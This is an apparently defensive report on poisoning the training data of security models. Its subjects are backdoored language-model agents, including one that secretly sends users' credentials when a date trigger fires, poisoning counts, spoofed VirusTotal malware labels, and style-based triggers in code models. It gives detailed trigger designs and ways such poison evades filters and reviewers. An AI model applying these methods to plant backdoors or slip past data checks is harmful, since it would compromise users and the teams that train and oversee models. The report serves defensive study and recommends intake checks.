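Only one of the three datasets Bowen and colleagues used planted a backdoor. It trained models to write secure web code when the prompt gave one year and flawed code when it gave the following year. Of the other two datasets, one weakened refusals and the other planted a political bias. For the code backdoor, Bowen and colleagues call the evidence that larger models learn faster "inconclusive but suggestive". Most of the OpenAI models they tested did not learn the backdoor at all, although GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree with 100 poisoned examples.

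Every dataset had 5,000 examples, so the number and percentage of poisoned examples rose together, and these experiments can't show which mattered. They may still help explain the pretraining result. Souly and colleagues suggest that a larger model's greater susceptibility to poisoning may offset the extra clean text it is trained on.

### Harder behaviours need more

Gibberish, German and "Sure" are all simple outputs. Two experiments from September and October 2026 planted actions instead, and the counts went up sharply.

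In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the system date fell in a chosen year, the agent ran the command the user wanted and also one that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. Across 161 training runs, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests.

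The backdoor never took hold in runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up nearly half the data. It often took hold from about 1,000. The share of poison predicted success less well. The backdoor took hold in 22 of 48 runs with 25 to 35 per cent poison, but in only 6 of 17 with 35 to 45 per cent. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a bigger clean corpus does not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. However, they never used more than 3,181 clean examples, so 750 poisoned ones always made up at least 19 per cent of the data. Their runs don't show whether 1,000 would be enough among 100,000.

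Clean data did help to keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2 per cent of untriggered requests, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. Attack success also depended on chance, ranging from 23 to 99.7 per cent across four runs that used 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their random seed. The final training losses of these runs were almost identical, so a team watching the loss would not have noticed the difference.

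Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested 250 documents directly. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as command-line agents. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. With 250 poisoned documents, no agent did so. With 2,500, an agent did so for at most 1.4 per cent of triggered prompts, even though one success in 32 attempts was enough for a prompt to count. Each of these low-count settings was run with one seed.

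Roughly half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1 per cent of the text, had a large effect on the biggest model only when they stated the rule in ordinary prose and the trigger was a type of file path. In that form, the attack worked on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 3.2 per cent when the documents showed the rule through sample conversations.

This does not refute the earlier result. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues tested for an exact command after three further stages of clean training, and either difference could explain the gap. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that success with gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy for stealing data. The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour learned in pretraining and is not a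 threshold for fine-tuning a security model.

The choice of poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed in three backdoor tests on LLaMA-3-8B. Attack success ranged from 3 to 80 per cent depending only on which poisoned examples they used. Researchers usually draw these examples at random from a pool, but an attacker who can do a few hundred trial runs can pick a stronger set, and so may need fewer examples than the published count.

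### A budget for a security dataset

The security dataset CyberLLMInstruct has 54,928 pairs, so 250 poisoned pairs would make up about 0.46 per cent of it. A supplier who guaranteed that 99 per cent of the pairs were sound could still deliver up to 549 bad ones, more than twice 250 and about eleven times the threshold in the "Sure" experiments. A limit on poisoned pairs should therefore include a maximum number as well as a percentage.

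The percentage still matters because it determines how hard the poison is to find. The table extends the earlier example of a reviewer who reads 1,000 random items. It assumes that each dataset contains 250 poisoned items and that the reviewer recognises any they read.

| Dataset | 250 items as a share | Poisoned items the reviewer can expect to see | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 labelled alerts | 5% | 50 | Practically zero |
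| CyberLLMInstruct (54,928 pairs) | 0.46% | 4.6 | 1% |
| SecKnowledge, first step (152,874 instructions) | 0.16% | 1.6 | 19% |
| RedSage web text (about 13 million documents) | 0.002% | 0.02 | 98% |

If an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples regardless of dataset size, a larger dataset helps the attacker because those examples are harder to spot.

A team should also count the original documents behind its examples. CTISec-Instruct-50K has about 15 pairs per entry, so altering 17 entries would be enough to produce 250 poisoned pairs. Nobody has shown that 15 rewordings of one false claim teach a model as much as 15 separate examples would, but it is safer to assume they do.

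What matters most for a classifier may be how many clean examples contradict the poison. In the small alert classifier from the first section, no clean alert contained the attacker's user name. Suppose instead that c correctly labelled malicious alerts contain it, alongside k poisoned ones labelled benign, and that all of them mention the suspicious tool. With the other weights fixed, the name's weight stops moving when the two groups push equally hard. If p is the probability of "benign" that the model gives these alerts, that happens when

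k(1 − p) = c × p, so p = k / (k + c).

With ten poisoned alerts and no contradicting ones, p approaches 100 per cent. Ten contradicting alerts bring it down to 50 per cent, and ninety bring it down to 10 per cent, the probability the model would have given without any poison. In the formula, p depends on the share of poisoned examples among those that contain the trigger, not on the total size of the dataset.

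This suggests why an attacker may need a fixed number of poisoned examples in some cases and a fixed percentage in others. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 100,000 clean examples, which were ordinary instructions without the trigger. These examples never contradicted the backdoor, so a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough. If the trigger is a feature found in 1 per cent of correctly labelled malicious alerts, c grows with the dataset, and the attacker needs a fixed percentage. A larger network can avoid this limit by learning a rare combination of common features.

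A trigger therefore need not be a rare word. Tan and colleagues found that a common English word worked about as well as an unusual one, but they always placed it at the end of the prompt, where it would seldom appear in ordinary text. To judge a possible trigger, a team should count the clean examples in its data that have the trigger in the same position and give the right answer.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings, so an estimate made under one set of them may not hold under another. If a model makes five passes over data containing 50 poisoned examples, it sees poison 250 times, although it also sees each clean example five times. In the German test, a learning rate sixteen times higher cut the number needed by a factor of 4.5, so the number doesn't fall in proportion to the learning rate.

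A team can measure its own threshold by planting a harmless test trigger in copies of its dataset, for example at 25, 50, 100, 250 and 1,000 examples. It then trains a model on each copy with its usual settings and tests for the behaviour it fears most, such as calling a malicious alert benign. This need not take much compute, since all 161 runs by Pallakonda and colleagues took at most about 270 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. Each count needs several random seeds, and the lowest count at which the trigger works in any run is a safer guide than the average. Even that count may be too high if the team chose its poisoned examples at random, because Muhamed and colleagues got much stronger attacks from the same number of selected examples.

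## Checking malware labels taken from antivirus engines

The counts in the previous section apply to poisoned examples that already carry the label the attacker wants. In a malware feed, antivirus engines supply the labels, so an attacker has to either submit files whose correct labels serve the attack or get the engines to mislabel files. The evidence on both methods comes from malware detectors that learn from file contents, and none of the studies below fine-tuned a language model.

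### How a file gets its label

Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, which scans it with more than 70 antivirus engines and stores a copy. Each engine classifies the file as malicious or not, and subscribers to VirusTotal's data feeds can download the file and these results. A dataset builder counts the engines that flagged the file and converts the count to a label using a fixed rule. The builder then extracts features from the file and trains a detector on them.

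*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) explains that security companies train on files uploaded by strangers because a good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and enough different kinds of legitimate software are especially hard to collect. A team that never uses VirusTotal can still inherit its verdicts by downloading a dataset. EMBER, a public collection of features from Windows programs, takes its labels from VirusTotal, according to *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Two similar collections, BODMAS and SOREL-20M, also rely partly on antivirus verdicts.

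An authentic label can be wrong because engines and detectors examine different things. Many engines search for signatures, short byte sequences or file fingerprints known from earlier malware. A detector usually learns from broader measurements, such as how often each byte value occurs or which functions the program imports. Changing a few bytes can add or remove a signature while those measurements stay almost the same. The altered file then gets the opposite label from the original, although the detector can hardly tell the two apart. Confirming that the label came from VirusTotal doesn't reveal the error, because the engines did return those verdicts.

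### Backdoors that leave the label correct

Severi and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not influence the engines. They used clean-label poisoning, adding a trigger (a particular combination of feature values) to benign Windows programs in the training set and later to malware. When 6,000 programs, or 1 per cent of EMBER's training set, contained the trigger, a standard detector missed more than 97 per cent of the malware carrying the trigger that it would otherwise have caught.

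In that test, the attacker could set the chosen features to any value found in benign files. Real programs are harder to change without breaking them. When the researchers limited themselves to 17 features they could alter in working files, the same strategy got about 44 per cent of triggered malware past the detector.

They also ran altered benign programs in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does, and scanned them with two antivirus products. All the programs kept their benign labels. A filter that looks for unusual examples found all 6,000 poisoned files, but it also flagged about 11,500 good ones. When they chose a trigger that blended in with ordinary software, the same filter found only 204 poisoned files. That version of the attack was weaker, though, and got 17 per cent of triggered malware past detection.

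Malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, designed a trigger that works only in combination with characteristics shared by one malware family. The poison was about 100 benign apps with correct labels, or 0.1 per cent of an Android detector's training set. Across ten families, the detector missed between 74 and 98 per cent of triggered malware from the family the attacker wanted to protect.

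The trigger was not always so selective. For the Leadbolt family, it worked on 93 per cent of the family's own samples and 9 per cent of other malware, while for the Cussul family the figures were 92 and 66 per cent. A team that tests a suspected trigger on a random mix of malware might see little effect and dismiss it, so the team should check each family's results separately.

The AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2023), also describes a reported case on VirusTotal itself and credits the report to McAfee's Advanced Threat Research team. Someone used a tool that rewrites program code to turn one ransomware file into a series of variants. All of them had the same compile time and some would not run, but they still carried the label of the original ransomware family. The case is good evidence that broken files can get a malware label, but weaker evidence of harm, because the variants would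 do harm only if a detector trained on them and became worse as a result.

### Benign apps that engines call malicious

In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) showed how to get harmless apps labelled as malware, which they call label spoofing. They took benign Android apps and added a tiny file that antivirus engines recognise as malicious to the apps' resources, which three widely used feature extractors ignore. The apps remained harmless. The engines correctly detected a known malicious file, but a dataset builder who counted their verdicts would have labelled the whole app as malware.

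The researchers uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal. Engines flagged every one, with an average of 13 detections per app from 62 engines. To rule out repackaging as the cause, the researchers also uploaded 20,284 apps they had unpacked and rebuilt without the malicious file, and no engine flagged any of them. VirusTotal deleted the 160 spoofed apps at the researchers' request.

The researchers simulated the effect on detectors to avoid polluting the service further. Spoofing 1 per cent of the training set, or 328 apps, did little damage overall. Detection rates fell by no more than 2 percentage points in any of the five detectors tested when each was set to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of benign apps. At a stricter setting of 0.1 per cent, a neural network's detection rate dropped from 55 to 43 per cent, but its results varied so much between runs that the size of this drop is uncertain.

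Harming one particular app took far less poison. The researchers added five altered copies of the TikTok app with malicious labels, which made up 0.015 per cent of the training set. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, four of the five detectors then classified the genuine app as malicious in every run, and the fifth did so in 80 per cent of runs. At the stricter setting, the share of runs ranged from zero to 90 per cent depending on the detector, and even 1,000 copies failed to make one detector flag the app. The experiment covered only one app. The copies were altered feature values, not real apps scanned by VirusTotal, so the researchers tested obtaining the wrong labels separately from training on them.

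They also tried a defence that removes a training example when its label disagrees with those of its nearest neighbours. With 100 poisoned copies, the attack still succeeded 90 to 100 per cent of the time against all five detectors at the 1 per cent setting. The poisoned copies were one another's nearest neighbours, so their wrong labels agreed. Even without an attack, the defence cut the share of malware one detector caught from 67 to 19 per cent at the stricter setting.

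### Wrong labels in both directions

Yang, Wang and colleagues extended the idea to Windows programs and to the more dangerous case, in which malware gets a benign label. They queried 13 antivirus engines to find the few bytes in a malicious file that each engine's verdict depended on. Changing those bytes reversed the verdict 91 per cent of the time on average. To get benign programs labelled as malware, they copied in byte sequences from malware, which worked 86 per cent of the time on average across ten of the engines. They found no sequence that worked on the other three.

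They then tested how the wrong labels affected training. Their dataset had 241,070 Windows files, about half of them malicious, and they trained eight detectors covering six kinds of features on roughly 169,000 of these files. They chose 60 targets, 30 malicious and 30 benign, that all the detectors had classified correctly. For each target, they added between 5 and 100 altered copies with the opposite label to the training data and retrained the detectors from scratch. They counted an attack as successful if a detector then misclassified the original, unaltered target, which makes this targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor.

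| Altered copies per target | Poisoning rate per target | Poisoning rate for all 60 targets | Success with labels from Microsoft Defender | Success with labels from all 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 65% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 80% | 70% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 91% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 98% | 92% |

The paper's main result is an average success rate of 92.08 per cent with 0.06 per cent poison. That small percentage is the amount for a single target. The researchers attacked all 60 at once, so poison made up 3.7 per cent of the whole training set. (Six thousand copies added to 169,000 files would be 3.4 per cent, slightly below the paper's figure.)

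A separate test with one target at a time better supports the 0.06 per cent figure. The targets were the WannaCry ransomware and a benign program from the antivirus company Kaspersky. In each case, 100 altered copies of the target made up 0.06 per cent of the training set and were the only poison in it, and all eight detectors misclassified the original. However, the test covered only those two files.

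Results for individual detectors were uneven. With labels from 13 engines, success against one detector fell from 97 to 70 per cent when the number of copies per target rose from 25 to 50. Differences of a few points between rows of the table may therefore be due to chance.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, was 97.43 per cent without poisoning and fell by at most 0.15 percentage points with it.

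The researchers also applied six published defences to the runs with the most poison. Five of them removed the 5 per cent of files in each class that looked most suspicious. The sixth trained five models on separate parts of the data and combined their answers. With labels from 13 engines, the attack still succeeded an average of 82.14 per cent of the time against the strongest defence, according to the paper, although the eight results behind that figure average 82.9. These defences mostly look for examples that stand out, and the altered files resembled ordinary ones.

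The researchers ran all 13 engines on their own computer and counted a file as benign only if no engine flagged it. VirusTotal has more than five times as many engines, so they also submitted 30 altered benign programs and 30 altered malware files there. The alterations raised the average number of detections from 0 to 25.9 for the benign programs and lowered it from 52.4 to 29.4 for the malware. The malware's average was still well above the zero or very few detections that a benign label normally requires.

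The rule for turning detections into labels therefore matters. The table applies three rules to the average results on VirusTotal.

| Detections needed for a malicious label | Altered benign Windows programs (25.9) | Spoofed Android apps (13) | Altered Windows malware (29.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more, used by Yang, Chen and colleagues | Malicious (wrong) | Malicious (wrong) | Malicious (correct) |
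| About 10 or more, which Yang, Wang and colleagues call common | Malicious (wrong) | Malicious (wrong) | Malicious (correct) |
| 40 or more, as in EMBER according to Severi and colleagues | No malicious label | No malicious label | No malicious label |

The experiments on the real service show that an attacker can get legitimate software labelled as malware, but not that malware can get a benign label there. Yang, Wang and colleagues think it might be possible to alter the bytes that matter to all 70 or so engines, but they did not try. A threshold of 40 engines would have kept out most of these false malware labels, but it would also exclude malware that fewer than 40 engines recognise, which probably includes many of the newest samples.

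### Mislabelled malware in a continuous feed

In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) studied what happens if malware labeled benign enters a detector's training data, to which the defender keeps adding new files. They added imported functions or whole sections from benign programs to malware, and assumed that the defender would label the modified files benign. The experiments used a subset of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning.

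The lightest modification reduced recall (the share of malware that the detector caught) the most, from 0.947 to 0.860 at a poisoning rate of 2.85 per cent. With heavier modifications, recall was about 0.93, even at roughly twice the poisoning rate. Performance stayed stable when the same files had correct labels, so the wrong labels caused the loss.

However, the detector also raised fewer false alarms. It missed about 140 of every 1,000 malicious files instead of 53, but wrongly flagged 9 of every 1,000 benign files instead of 32. The ROC AUC, which is the chance that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random benign one, barely changed, from 0.9922 to 0.9918. The decision threshold, the score at which the detector calls a file malicious, rose from 0.597 to 0.794. The poisoned detector ranked files almost as well as before, so part of the lost recall may come only from the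 higher threshold.

The poison may have raised the threshold. Dolejš and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. If the data used to set a threshold include malware with benign labels, those files tend to score high and count as false alarms, so the threshold has to rise to exclude them. They did not test this explanation. A team can check its own detector by resetting the threshold on a small collection of files whose labels it trusts. If recall recovers, the poison mainly shifted the threshold. A stable ROC AUC does not prove that a detector is safe, because an attack on 60 files among tens of thousands would hardly change it.

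The lightest modification changed the verdict of the attacker's own model from malicious to benign for only 2.9 per cent of files, compared with 50.8 per cent for the heaviest. The files with the lightest modification therefore did the most damage when mislabelled, but were also the least likely to fool a model into mislabelling them.

As a defence, the researchers use three models, each trained on separate data, to filter files before they enter the training set. One model examines a file's byte distribution, one its text strings and software libraries, and one its structure. A file enters the training set only if all three models agree about it. Otherwise, an analyst has to review it.

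The filter caught 95.6 per cent of the most heavily modified files (the structural model alone caught 94.2 per cent) and let through 84.5 per cent of clean ones. For the lightest modification, which did the most damage, the researchers report no detection rate, only that the added imports remain highly detectable by the structural model.

If a feed delivers 10,000 files, 100 of them poisoned, and the published rates hold, the filter sets aside about 96 poisoned files and 1,530 clean ones. Analysts then have to look through about 16 clean files for each poisoned one. About four poisoned files still get through. That is close to the five copies per target that often sufficed in the experiments by Lan and colleagues and by Yang, Wang and colleagues, though all four would have to be copies of the same target to do comparable harm.

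### Checks before and after training

None of these studies tested a complete set of intake rules. Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend several checks, including separating public submissions from trusted sources, but leave testing such rules to future work. The argument for the checks below is therefore based on how the attacks work.

A team can keep a new file out of training for some weeks, then scan it again and use the later verdicts. By then, engines may have new signatures for altered malware, or a vendor may have corrected a false alarm. An abrupt change in the verdicts is a reason to look at the file more closely. Waiting helps less against label spoofing, because the app really does contain a malicious file and vendors have no reason to withdraw the detection. A longer delay makes the labels more reliable, but it also keeps the newest malware out of the training set and leaves the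 detector less current.

Running the file in a sandbox gives evidence that doesn't depend on signatures. If engines flag an app that does nothing harmful, or clear a program that starts encrypting documents, an analyst should decide the label. A file that fails to run should not count as benign. Yang, Wang and colleagues point out that poisoned files don't need to work, because they only have to enter the training set. Malware can also stay inactive when it detects a sandbox. The check can't detect the backdoors of Severi and colleagues, which were planted with programs that really were harmless.

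Comparing engines with one another is less informative. Yang, Wang and colleagues got all 13 engines they used to agree on wrong labels. Lan and colleagues found that even products from the same vendor can disagree. Three antivirus products flagged one of the team's spoofed apps on a simulated phone, although the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal had not.

Near-duplicates are a more promising sign, because these attacks depend on many slightly different copies of one file. An ordinary hash doesn't reveal them, since changing one byte changes the whole hash, but a fuzzy hash gives similar values for similar files. Dolejš and colleagues used a fuzzy hash to remove near-duplicates before building their dataset. A team can group similar files this way, keep only one or two from each group, and look for groups that contain both labels.

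The team should compare each group with files whose labels it has verified, because counting labels within the group is not enough. If 100 altered copies of a known malicious file arrive with benign labels, the wrong labels outnumber the correct one by 100 to 1, which is how the neighbour-based defence failed. One verified original is enough to reveal the conflict, and the analyst can then investigate it once instead of checking 100 files separately. A conflict does not always mean poisoning, since criminals also hide malicious code in copies of legitimate programs, and in that case the original and the copy should have opposite labels.

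The team can quarantine files from new submitters until a second, independent source confirms the label. The earlier cap on training examples from any one source also applies here, and the team can treat a batch of files with the same compile time as a single submission. The batch rule would have caught the ransomware variants in the AVID case. These rules work only if the feed identifies its submitters, and a patient attacker can get around them by opening several accounts. Quarantine also delays legitimate programs from small developers, who may be new submitters.

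After each retraining, the team should test the detector on a watch list of important files, such as its own software, its customers' main programs and well-known malware. Yang, Wang and colleagues changed the verdicts on original, unaltered files, so this test would reveal such an attack on any file in the list, but not on other files. If the labels are verified, the team can also use the list to supply the originals for the near-duplicate check, and use a separate part of it to set the decision threshold.

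### What carries over to language models

Yang, Wang and colleagues retrained all eight detectors from scratch, and the other studies also trained detectors on their own data instead of adapting a large pretrained model. A language model also takes different input, namely text such as a program's code, a list of its imported functions or a sandbox report.

The label problem also affects language models. If a team turns scan results into training answers and writes "malicious" whenever ten engines flag a file, a spoofed app gives a language model the same wrong answer that it gives any other detector. The same intake checks apply, because they examine the file and its label before training begins.

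Five copies of an app were enough to mislead several Android detectors because the copies and the original had almost the same features. That number doesn't carry over to a language model, where the similarity depends on the text that the team produces from each file. A sandbox report on a spoofed app may be identical to the report on the original, since the added file doesn't change what the app does. With five wrong answers and one right answer for the same text, the formula from the previous section gives the wrong answer a probability of 5 / 6, or 83 per cent. If the text includes the scan verdicts, the spoofed copy and the original look different, but the model may learn to repeat the engines' verdicts.

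That calculation also doesn't account for what the base model learned in pretraining. A large language model's pretraining data probably includes a good deal about WannaCry, which might make a few wrong labels less effective. A team can test this by extending the planting experiment from the previous section. It would add mislabelled copies of a well-known file and of an obscure one to a test version of its dataset, then count how many copies of each are needed to change the model's answer.

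## Vetting code used to train vulnerability models

Programmers can rename a variable, swap one kind of loop for another or add a line that never runs, and the program still does the same thing. An attacker can use any of these changes as a trigger.

Attackers poison a vulnerability detector, which judges whether code is safe, to make it pass flawed code, and a code generator, which writes or repairs code, to make it produce flawed code. A generator's poisoned training data usually contains insecure code that reviewers can look for, but a poisoned example in a detector's training data may be wrong only in its label.

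### How a name comes to mean "safe"

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual attack on a detector. The attacker takes a few defective functions, renames a variable or function in each to a chosen name, and labels them non-defective. The name doesn't affect what the code does. As with the user name in the earlier alert example, no clean example labeled defective contains the name, so the model learns to treat it as a sign of safety.

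A name is also easier to learn than a real flaw. To recognise a flaw, a model may have to work out whether a program checks the length of some text before copying it, whereas a name looks the same every time. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) trained CodeBERT, a small language model for code, on Devign, a collection of 27,318 C functions. Without poisoned training data, it judged whether a function was defective correctly 63.6 per cent of the time. Since 54.2 per cent of the functions are defective, a model that always answered "defective" would have scored only about 9 points lower.

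Detectors can learn shortcuts even when nobody has attacked them. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on C and C++ functions. After training on vulnerable functions and unrelated normal ones, Qwen3-8B wrongly flagged 23 per cent of normal functions in testing, but 94 per cent of functions whose developers had already fixed the vulnerability. It had apparently learned which kinds of function tend to be vulnerable rather than what makes them vulnerable. Models fine-tuned without written reasoning also did worse after harmless changes such as renaming, so a detector that relies on a name is not necessarily poisoned.

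### Coding style as a trigger

Earlier attacks on code models inserted odd names or dead code (statements that never run or have no effect). Ye and colleagues instead replaced common ways of writing code with rare equivalents, such as an unusual form of loop. They listed 25 patterns, measured how common each was in a large public collection of code, and looked for triggers mainly among those found in fewer than 10 per cent of programs.

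On defect detection with CodeBERT, the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time when 1 per cent of the training set (about 220 functions) was poisoned, 93 per cent when 5 per cent was poisoned, and 96 per cent when 10 per cent was poisoned. Accuracy on clean code fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points. Dead code was a stronger trigger, with a success rate of almost 100 per cent at the lowest poisoning rate.

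The style triggers were harder to find, however. With two larger models, four automatic screening methods caught an average of 18 to 21 per cent of the style-based poison, compared with 52 to 66 per cent of the poison with inserted triggers. Ye and colleagues also asked two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds to look for poisoned code, and each group decided by majority vote. The groups found 42 and 50 per cent of the style triggers, but 92 and 100 per cent of the dead code. The participants knew some of the examples were poisoned, so a reviewer who isn't expecting poison would probably find less.

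### Backdoors from a few dozen functions

In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) used much less poisoned data. They trained CodeBERT on 21,854 Devign functions and replaced 21 to 109 of the vulnerable ones (0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the training set) with copies that contained a trigger and were labelled "non-defective".

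They also tested whether choosing which functions to poison helps an attacker. Their method trains a trial model on a candidate set of poisoned functions. For each one, it measures how strongly the model favours the attacker's answer, then measures again with the trigger hidden or replaced with something harmless. It keeps the functions where the trigger makes the most difference, replaces some of the others, and repeats the process. The table shows how often the final detector classified vulnerable functions containing the trigger as safe.

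| Trigger | No poison | 21 poisoned functions, chosen at random | 21 poisoned functions, selected | 109 poisoned functions, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement that never runs | 57% | 61% | 71% | 97% |
| Varying statement that never runs | 56% | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| Check that always passes | 51% | 57% | 61% | 98% |
| Renamed function | 63% | 89% | 93% | 99.7% |
| Number written as an equivalent expression | 58% | 54% | 61% | 87% |

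Even an unpoisoned detector called 51 to 63 per cent of these vulnerable functions safe, so the first trigger's 71 per cent success rate is a gain of only 14 points. Renaming was by far the most efficient trigger, raising the rate from 63 to 89 per cent with only 21 randomly chosen functions. Ye and colleagues report a success rate of zero for unpoisoned models on the same collection, so the two studies apparently counted success differently, and their rates are not directly comparable.

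With only 21 poisoned functions, results typically varied by several points between runs, and Lee and colleagues ran the selection method just three times for each setting. To select functions this way, an attacker also needs at least part of the training set, although a quarter was enough in their tests. They tested no defences and attacked only CodeBERT and CodeT5, both small models by current standards.

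### How a context leads to insecure code

A code generator learns to continue a file from the text so far. If the training files that share some feature all continue with insecure code, the model learns to write insecure code when that feature is present. The feature could be a comment, a library or the layout of the file.

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who contributed training files could make a code-completion model recommend insecure encryption. That backdoor was not very stealthy, because it was triggered whenever a programmer used an encryption function. TrojanPuzzle (Aghakhani and colleagues, 2024) hid the insecure code in documentation text, outside the code that runs. CodeBreaker (Yan and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite insecure code so that automatic analysers would miss it.

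Later work also made the trigger harder to notice. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) trained models to write vulnerable Python when the surrounding code had the layout produced by a particular formatting tool. A developer who uses that tool activates the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the prompt. The training examples came in contrasting versions, with a vulnerable answer after code in that layout and a secure answer after code without it.

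On real scripts where input validation mattered, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote vulnerable code 91 per cent of the time with the trigger layout and 6 per cent without it. For database queries open to injection, the figures were 35 and 1 per cent. The attacker in this case trains and publishes the model. Tran and colleagues used more than 13,000 training examples for each type of weakness, so their results don't show that a few files planted in public repositories would have the same effect.

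Lee and colleagues tested an attacker who controls only the training data of a model that repairs Java functions. The attacker wanted the model to answer any function containing a trigger with the same patch, which included an infinite loop. With 93 poisoned examples among 46,680, the model did so 48 to 73 per cent of the time when the poisoned examples were chosen at random and 61 to 88 per cent when they were chosen deliberately. With 140 poisoned examples, the rate was at least 87 per cent either way.

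An attacker can also poison a code generator without using a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports that common screening methods have significant limitations against such attacks. Training on insecure code can even change a model's behaviour outside programming.

### What a poisoned program has to look like

Lee and colleagues list three properties a poisoned program needs to get through curation. It must compile, or a parser will reject it. It must behave as it did before it was poisoned, or tests and reviewers may catch the change. Its trigger must be rare in ordinary code, or harmless inputs will activate the backdoor.

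The first two properties constrain an attacker only if somebody checks for them. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) describes an attack that makes a detector label code safe whenever it contains a certain kind of syntax error. The attacker plants that rule in the instructions of a customised model, but could also plant the same trigger in a training set if nobody checks that the code parses.

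Each property also helps the defender:

- **It compiles.** A team can parse the code, which makes it possible to rename variables consistently or find lines that never run. Many vulnerability datasets store single functions that don't compile on their own, so the team may need a parser that tolerates missing parts.
- **It behaves as before.** If the original function was vulnerable, so is an equivalent copy, and a "safe" label on the copy must be wrong. A team can also rewrite code in an equivalent form without having to change its label.
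- **Its trigger is rare.** A team can look for rare features that always come with the same label. In Devign, 45.8 per cent of functions are non-defective. If names had nothing to do with labels, the chance that 21 functions with the same rare name would all be labelled non-defective is 0.458^21, or about 1 in 13 million.

Names in real code correlate with labels because functions from the same project share both naming habits and security practices. A list of suspicious names will therefore include harmless ones. The list grows much longer if the team has to consider combinations of features.

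### Checking history and duplicates

Ye and colleagues list several ways an attacker can get poisoned code into a training set: publishing a repository, submitting changes to a popular project, posting snippets on a forum, or inflating a repository's stars and copies so that dataset builders notice it. Popularity is therefore weak evidence of safety. A team should record the exact commit (saved version) that each function came from, and check who submitted it, who approved it and whether the project later reversed it. The hosting site's records are better evidence than the author and date in the commit, because Git, the usual version-control software, lets contributors set both.

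Linking each function to its original commit also lets the team compare the dataset's copy with the repository's. Lee and colleagues simulated poisoning by altering functions already in a dataset, and this comparison would reveal every altered copy. It would miss a function that the attacker had written and the project had accepted, because the two copies would match.

Deduplication can also reveal conflicting labels. Huang and colleagues merged three vulnerability datasets and used hashes to find identical functions, some of which had different labels in different datasets. An ordinary hash misses a copy with one renamed variable. Replacing all variable names with neutral ones and standardising the layout before hashing gives the renamed copy and the original the same hash, which exposes any disagreement between their labels.

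Looser matching, which also groups similar functions, needs more care with code than with malware. A vulnerable function and its fixed version may differ by a single line and should have opposite labels. A team that deleted near-duplicates from Huang and colleagues' data, which contain 19,418 fixed functions, would lose many of the examples that teach a model what a fix looks like. Only functions that are identical after normalisation should be expected to share a label.

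### Normalising the code

Normalisation rewrites all code in a standard form. For a detector, it can replace every local name with a neutral one, remove dead code and use one form of loop throughout. Replacing names prevents them from acting as triggers, but it also removes useful information, such as which variable holds a password. Normalisation suits generators less well because they need to learn sensible names and idioms from their training data.

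Normalising code removes only the differences that the rules cover. Ye and colleagues used an unusual loop as the trigger, and at a 5 per cent poisoning rate the attack initially succeeded 89 per cent of the time. Rewriting the loops in another form cut this to 7 per cent, but standardising a different feature of the code had no effect.

In a third test, they rewrote all the loops in the trigger's form, and the trigger's success rate rose to 99 per cent. They attribute this to the trigger spreading through the data. That is hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which a trigger's average success rate fell below 50 per cent when 60 per cent of the clean data contained it. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to rewrite loops in a common form that an attacker is unlikely to have used as a trigger.

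An attacker can also combine two patterns. One such pair had an average attack success rate of 81 per cent. The rate was still 80 per cent when the input lacked the weaker pattern, but fell to 27 per cent without the stronger one.

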